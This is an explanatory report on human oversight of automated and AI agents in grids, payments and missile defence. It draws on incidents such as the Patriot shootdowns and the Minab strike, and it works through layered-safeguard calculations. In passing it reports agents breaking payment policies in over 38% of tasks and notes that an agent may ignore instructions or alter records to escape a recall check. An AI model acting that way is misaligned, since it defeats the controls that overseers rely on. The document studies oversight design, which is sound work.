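On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The US Army then took the batteries off automatic mode. According to Breaking Defense, one unit misunderstood an order and accidentally switched automatic mode back on, and its battery killed a US Navy pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

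Real targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missile attacks and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A system that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real attacks.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that an Israeli military AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said a sample had shown the system to be wrong about 10% of the time. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. These claims come from journalists, not an official inquiry.

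If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that checks lasted seconds were probably wrong. The army has not published an error rate or review times that would settle the question.

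### The Minab school strike

The role of AI in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 remains uncertain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two US Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

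The explanation of how the mistake happened comes mostly from unnamed officials:

- The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. An analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.
- Staff reportedly expected Maven, which the company Palantir supplies, to identify outdated intelligence.
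- Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and nobody from the teams that protect civilians reviewed the site.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Several of these outlets repeat the same Bloomberg report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

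The Pentagon had not published its findings by 21 September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). On 13 July, members of Congress called for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

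If the officials' account is accurate, the staff and the software relied on the same outdated record. The staff also expected the software to catch an error that its maker says it was not responsible for catching. Another person approving the strike from the same database would probably have made the same mistake, but someone who compared the record with recent images might have noticed the school.

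### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

These results support a criticism that Ben Green of the University of Michigan made in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by letting governments adopt faulty systems and blame the person who approves the output. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using the system.

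Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let people understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also explicitly mentions automation bias. But it sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a company could formally comply even if its supervisor caught only one error in ten.

Defenders of these rules reply that supervisors do more than detect errors. They can take responsibility for a decision, which matters most where law or morality requires human judgement. They may also know things the machine does not. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five US missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Supervisors can also end an incident after missing its first error if they can pause the agent, revoke its access and restore a safe state.

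The reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to assume that they catch most errors. It is also weaker when supervisors lack the time or authority to act on what they know. A person who must approve a request every few seconds has little chance to use their judgement, and holding that person responsible will not prevent the next error.

Operators can plant harmless errors, as Anthropic did, to find out what their supervisors catch. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The practice measures d and makes targets less rare, which may keep people more alert. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and nobody knows what all of those will look like.

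### Approval, veto and audit

The three sectors can supervise an agent by approving each action, by watching it with the power to stop it, or by auditing its actions later. Which of these is practical depends largely on speed:

| | Power grids | Financial systems | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Planned switching | Loans and large transfers | Planned strikes on fixed targets |
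| Watch with a veto | Power flows that change over minutes | Orders that take hours to complete | Slow drones, and some missile defence |
| Audit later | Relay operations | Card payments and high-speed trades | All uses of force |

Human approval suits actions that are few, slow and hard to reverse. A grid operator may have days to check a switching plan, and a bank can delay a large transfer. Armed forces can also spend days checking a fixed target, but the Minab accounts suggest that they lose this advantage when they rush. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages about one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel and started earlier.

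A veto works only if the supervisor can recognise a problem and act before it causes harm. Citigroup's trader had time to cancel the last part of the mistaken order because the algorithm sold slowly. Operators could not have stopped the final collapse of the Iberian grid, which took seconds. A Patriot crew can stop a launch, but may not be able to find out within a minute whether the target is friendly.

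An audit allows time for careful checking, but it can only prevent later errors. It also finds rare errors slowly. If an agent errs once in 10,000 actions and an auditor checks 200 random actions a day, the auditor will find an error about every 50 days.

An organisation can combine these methods. The Singapore Consensus describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declines some high-risk tasks. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also restrict agents before the agents start work, for example by confining them to a test environment. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever sets up the agent decides this before the supervisor sees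 any of its actions.

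## Working from a tolerance to safeguards: three calculated cases

If an agent errs too often and its supervisors miss many of the errors, other safeguards have to make up the difference. The chemical industry calculates how much they must contribute with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes the basic formula:

frequency of harm = frequency of the starting event × chance that safeguard A fails × chance that safeguard B fails × …

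If the result is above the tolerated frequency, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one. The operator of an AI agent can work backwards:

1. State the harm and the highest frequency that is tolerable.
2. Divide this by the number of actions the agent takes in the same period, which gives the share of actions that may cause the harm.
3. Share the required reduction among the agent, automatic checks and people.

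Suppose the tolerance is one harmful action in a million. The agent could make a potentially harmful error once in 1,000 actions if an automatic check missed one error in 100 and a supervisor missed one in ten of those that got past the check. The supervisor would therefore have to catch 90% of the errors that reached them, but people in recent experiments caught between 14% and 60% of agents' errors. If the supervisor caught half, the agent could make such an error only once in 5,000 actions.

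### When the factors can be multiplied

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the starting event. Otherwise engineers have to use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident.

Littlewood and Rushby point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases will usually fail together more often than once in a million, because the same difficult cases tend to defeat both.

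They also found an exception, which grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults at all. If the chance that it has one is 1 in 100, the two systems fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two probabilities is safe here because a faultless backup works in difficult cases too, and whether it is faultless does not depend on the case. Engineers still have to justify the 1 in 100, for example with a precise specification and a proof, and nobody could plausibly make such a claim for a second language model.

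Analysts often fail to check whether errors are independent. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of fuel tanks that companies had submitted to the British regulator after the explosion at the Buncefield depot. Some studies treated linked errors as separate, which could make accidents look rarer than they are. Only one tested how the result changed with an uncertain input. One company applied a limit of one in a million to safety, environmental and financial risks without explaining what the limit measured. Methods for AI agents still have the same weakness. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) treats its main factors as independent and leaves correlation to future work.

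The same reasoning applies to people. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that researchers should assess an agent and its human partner together, because even an imperfect AI system is a useful second check if its mistakes differ from the human's.

### Safeguards that can carry a share

Fixed limits are the simplest safeguard. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a test in which an agent had to request a second authorisation for any payment above $5,000. The agents in that series of tests broke at least one policy in over 38% of the tasks they completed. The payment system should enforce such a limit itself, because an agent may ignore an instruction.

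A simpler controller can take over when the agent gets into difficulty. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides it into three parts: a capable controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026), so it need not perform as well as the capable one.

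For example, an agent might charge and discharge a large battery to earn as much as possible, while the backup holds the battery's output steady if the local voltage nears its limit. The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for it to work. The backup also needs a different design from the agent's. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of agents, cites experience from nuclear plants, where systems fail together mainly because identical copies of software contain the same faults.

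An operator can also simulate a command before carrying it out. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check that calculates how a proposed command would change the power flows in a model of the grid. If the command would overload a line, split the grid or cut off too many customers, the check rejects it and refers it to a person or a separately certified controller. On a small test network, the check took less than a thousandth of a second.

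A delay, such as a one-day hold on bank transfers, helps only if someone examines the action in the meantime and can recognise the error. Some actions can be reversed without a delay. Grid-Agent, a research system that Al-Refai and colleagues describe, tests its remedies in an isolated environment and can roll them back.

Finally, an operator can widen an agent's authority as evidence accumulates. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend separate permissions for giving advice, supervising and operating equipment. An agent would start by advising and have to earn the other permissions.

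### A grid agent with a power-flow check

The numbers for the agents in all three cases are illustrative. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 commands a day to switches and generators, and the utility tolerates one harmful command in ten years. The agent will send 3.65 million commands in that time, so the tolerable rate is about 2.7 harmful commands in ten million. By the rule of three, showing that the agent alone meets this rate would take about 11 million trials without a failure.

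Now suppose a power-flow check blocks 99.9% of harmful commands. The agent may then issue about 2.7 harmful commands in 10,000, or 100 a year, and about 11,000 failure-free trials would be enough to show that it meets this limit.

The utility would also need evidence for the 99.9%, such as a test in which the check blocked 3,000 harmful commands without a miss. Rafy's check blocked all 461 unsafe commands in the main experiment, which shows a miss rate below about 0.65%, but not below 0.1%. That experiment also used the same grid model to run the check and decide which commands were unsafe, so the check could not be wrong about the grid.

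Suppose next that a tenth of the agent's harmful commands come from errors in model data that the check also uses, such as a line rating that is too high. The check will miss all of these, as well as 0.1% of the others:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, or about 10%

An agent that issued 100 harmful commands a year would now cause harm about ten times a year instead of once in ten years. To return to the tolerance, its error rate would have to be about 100 times lower:

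| Safeguard | Harmful commands it misses | Agent's permitted error rate | Failure-free trials | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million | 30 years |
| Check with independent errors | 0.1% | 1 in 3,650 | 11,000 | 11 days |
| Check that shares a tenth of the agent's errors | 10.1% | 1 in 368,000 | 1.1 million | 3 years |
| The same check, plus measurements that catch 71% of the shared errors | 3.0% | 1 in 109,000 | 327,000 | 11 months |

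A miss rate of 10% is realistic. When Rafy made the actual line ratings 5% lower than those in the model, the check accepted 10% of unsafe commands. When the ratings were 20% lower, it accepted 30%. With errors of up to 20% in the measured demand, it accepted only 5.6%, partly because errors at different points cancelled out.

The 71% in the last row comes from *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), which tested requests to let solar plants export more power to a local network. Electricity in the network flows on three separate conductors, called phases, and utilities' records of which plant is on which phase are often wrong. A power-flow check approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were correct and 42% when one plant was recorded on the wrong phase.

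Xia then added readings from customers' meters and a trial step, which made part of the change and compared the measured effect with the prediction. This reduced the 42% to 12%. The meters were not completely independent because the utility's records also assigned them to phases. With correct records, the extra checks also raised the share of safe requests rejected from 3% to 22%. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so both kinds of error would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

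The check's accuracy mattered more than whether its use was compulsory. When Xia made the check optional, two Claude models still used it in 93% and 100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the check had approved nearly all the commands that caused them.

Shared data can also spoil the test of the agent. If testers use the faulty model to judge whether each command was harmful, the agent could pass all 1.1 million trials without revealing the shared errors. The testers need real measurements, or a simulator to which they have deliberately added errors hidden from the agent and the check.

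People can provide part of the reduction if they check something other than the shared model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, recommends training staff to compare AI output with other sensor readings, such as voltage, and with what they can see and hear. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. In this case the agent proposes commands and conventional software decides whether they are safe. But the utility still relies on the agent to be right most of the time, so this only partly addresses CISA's concern.

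The utility can use the same calculation to decide how quickly to widen the agent's authority. With the independent check, 1,100 proposals without a failure would justify 100 commands a day, and 11,000 would justify 1,000. The utility should count only proposals made in similar conditions.

### A payments agent with a loss cap and a recall period

Suppose a firm's agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices every day, and the firm will accept losses of $250,000 a year. The agent can fail in two ways:

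- About once a month, it gets stuck and pays the same invoices repeatedly. If nothing stopped it, it would empty an account that holds $5 million.
- It overpays 1% of invoices by an average of $25.

Two controls limit the repeated payments. The payment system stops the agent once the day's payments exceed the firm's purchase orders by $50,000 in total. It also holds non-urgent payments, which make up nine-tenths of the money, for 24 hours so that staff can recall them. Staff decide which payments are urgent, because otherwise the agent could avoid the delay.

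| Controls | Loss from one incident | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $60 million |
| Cap | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Cap and recall period | $5,000 | $60,000 |

The controls reduce the loss by a factor of 1,000 without making the agent more accurate. If the cap failed in one incident in 100, the firm would lose $500,000 about every eight years, or another $60,000 a year on average. The firm can test the cap cheaply with simulated faults. If the cap stopped 3,000 in a row, the average loss from cap failures would probably be below $6,000 a year.

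The small overpayments come to $500 a day, which is far below the cap, but over a year they total $182,500, three times the loss from the monthly incidents. A cap low enough to catch them would also stop correct payments, and the recall period doesn't help if nobody notices that a payment is $25 too high.

Altogether the firm would lose about $248,500 a year, just within its tolerance. If the agent overpaid 2% of invoices instead of 1%, the overpayments alone would cost $365,000. A limit on losses therefore still implies a maximum rate for small errors, here about 1%. The firm can check whether the agent stays below that rate by auditing a random sample of payments. If ten of 2,000 sampled payments were wrong, the overall error rate would probably be below 0.85%.

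The recall period works only if staff check the payments against independent information. If they use a supplier record that the agent has already altered, they may recall nothing, and each incident would cost the full $50,000.

### A defensive interceptor

A missile-defence battery cannot undo a hit on a friendly aircraft, but people may also die if it waits too long to fire at a missile. After the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the Patriot system had too much autonomy and its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies objects and recommends a response, and a person decides whether to fire.

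Mistaken engagements still happen. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, though the pilot survived. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three US F-15Es in March.

A defensive system can give each object a score for how likely it is to be a missile, and fire if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more aircraft but lets more missiles through. Suppose a campaign involves 40,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles, that each wrongful engagement kills a crew of two, and that each missile that gets through kills 20 people. Suppose also that a person who confirms each shot would prevent half of the wrongful engagements, but that the delay would let through one in 20 of the missiles the system would have stopped:

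| Threshold | Aircraft hit by mistake | Missiles missed | Deaths without confirmation | Deaths with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 (1 in 1,000 flights) | 0.2 (2%) | 84 | 54 |
| Medium | 10 (1 in 4,000) | 0.5 (5%) | 30 | 30 |
| High | 1 (1 in 40,000) | 1.5 (15%) | 32 | 40 |
| Very high | 0.1 (1 in 400,000) | 3 (30%) | 60 | 67 |

Requiring a person to approve each shot reduces deaths at the low threshold, makes almost no difference at the medium one and increases deaths at the higher ones. Whether to require approval therefore depends partly on the threshold.

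Without confirmation, the medium and high thresholds lead to nearly the same number of deaths. At the medium threshold, the battery kills 20 of its own side's aircrew and enemy missiles kill ten people, while at the high threshold the battery kills two and missiles kill 30. Choosing between them requires a value judgement as well as statistics. If a commander gave twice as much weight to people killed by mistake as to people killed by the enemy, the high threshold would be better, with a weighted total of 34 against 50 for the medium threshold.

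The number of flights, the error rates and the deaths from each missile are matters of fact, though all are uncertain. If each missile would kill 100 people instead of 20, the medium threshold would be clearly better than the high one, because it would lead to 70 deaths rather than 152. The value judgements are how to weigh killing someone against failing to protect someone, whether civilians count for more than soldiers, and whether it is acceptable to add up deaths this way at all.

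Limiting where the battery may fire can help more than adjusting the threshold. If commanders kept nine in ten friendly flights out of the area, the medium threshold would lead to 12 deaths instead of 30, without letting any more missiles through.

To show that the system mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 40,000 for a missile, testers would need 120,000 flights without such a mistake, three times as many as were flown in the whole campaign. They could replay recorded flights, but aircraft may behave differently in a war. They would need only about 70 realistic attacks to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 15% one, though each attack is much harder to stage than a friendly flight.

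### The three cases compared

| | Grid commands | Supplier payments | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | One harmful command in ten years | Losses of $250,000 a year | A chosen balance between aircraft hit by mistake and missiles missed |
| Main safeguard | Power-flow check and independent measurements | Loss cap and 24-hour recall period | Firing threshold and limits on area |
| Test evidence | 11,000 failure-free trials, or up to 1.1 million if the check shares the agent's data | 3,000 simulated faults and an audit of 2,000 payments | 120,000 friendly flights for the high threshold, and about 70 realistic attacks |
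| Human role | Compare the model with measurements and handle rejected commands | Recall mistaken payments and audit a sample | Set the threshold and area beforehand, and confirm shots if there is time |

People who derive a ceiling on the error rate from the harm would accept the method in the grid case but might reject the 99.9% figure, because no published test of such a check has demonstrated it. They would object more strongly to the interceptor case, which minimizes the average number of deaths without limiting how often the battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft. At the medium threshold, the battery would shoot down ten friendly aircraft in one campaign.

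Those who prefer to limit the loss would object that the grid case treats a command that cuts off one street the same as one that cuts off a city. They might restrict each command to equipment that serves 1,000 customers and then tolerate more errors. This would help with local outages but would not cap the loss as reliably as a limit on payments does, because a cascade can spread far beyond the equipment the agent disconnected. They might also have the battery stop after each shot until someone has checked the result, which would be dangerous if several missiles arrived together.

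Supporters of parity would point out that none of the tolerances depends on how often people err. If human operators cause a harmful outage once every five years, an agent that causes one every eight years fails the grid test, but rejecting it would mean eight outages in 40 years instead of five. The utility could reply that it should hold its operators to the stricter standard too, by running the same power-flow check on their commands.

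People who require human judgement would probably object little to the payments agent. The ICRC would also allow autonomous fire at missiles in places without civilians, if a person could intervene. But people who require human judgement would object to the columns of deaths in the interceptor case, which count a pilot killed by mistake the same as someone killed by a missile. A commander could reply that holding fire is also a decision about who will die. A battery that never fired would hit no friendly aircraft, but the ten missiles in this example would kill 200 people.
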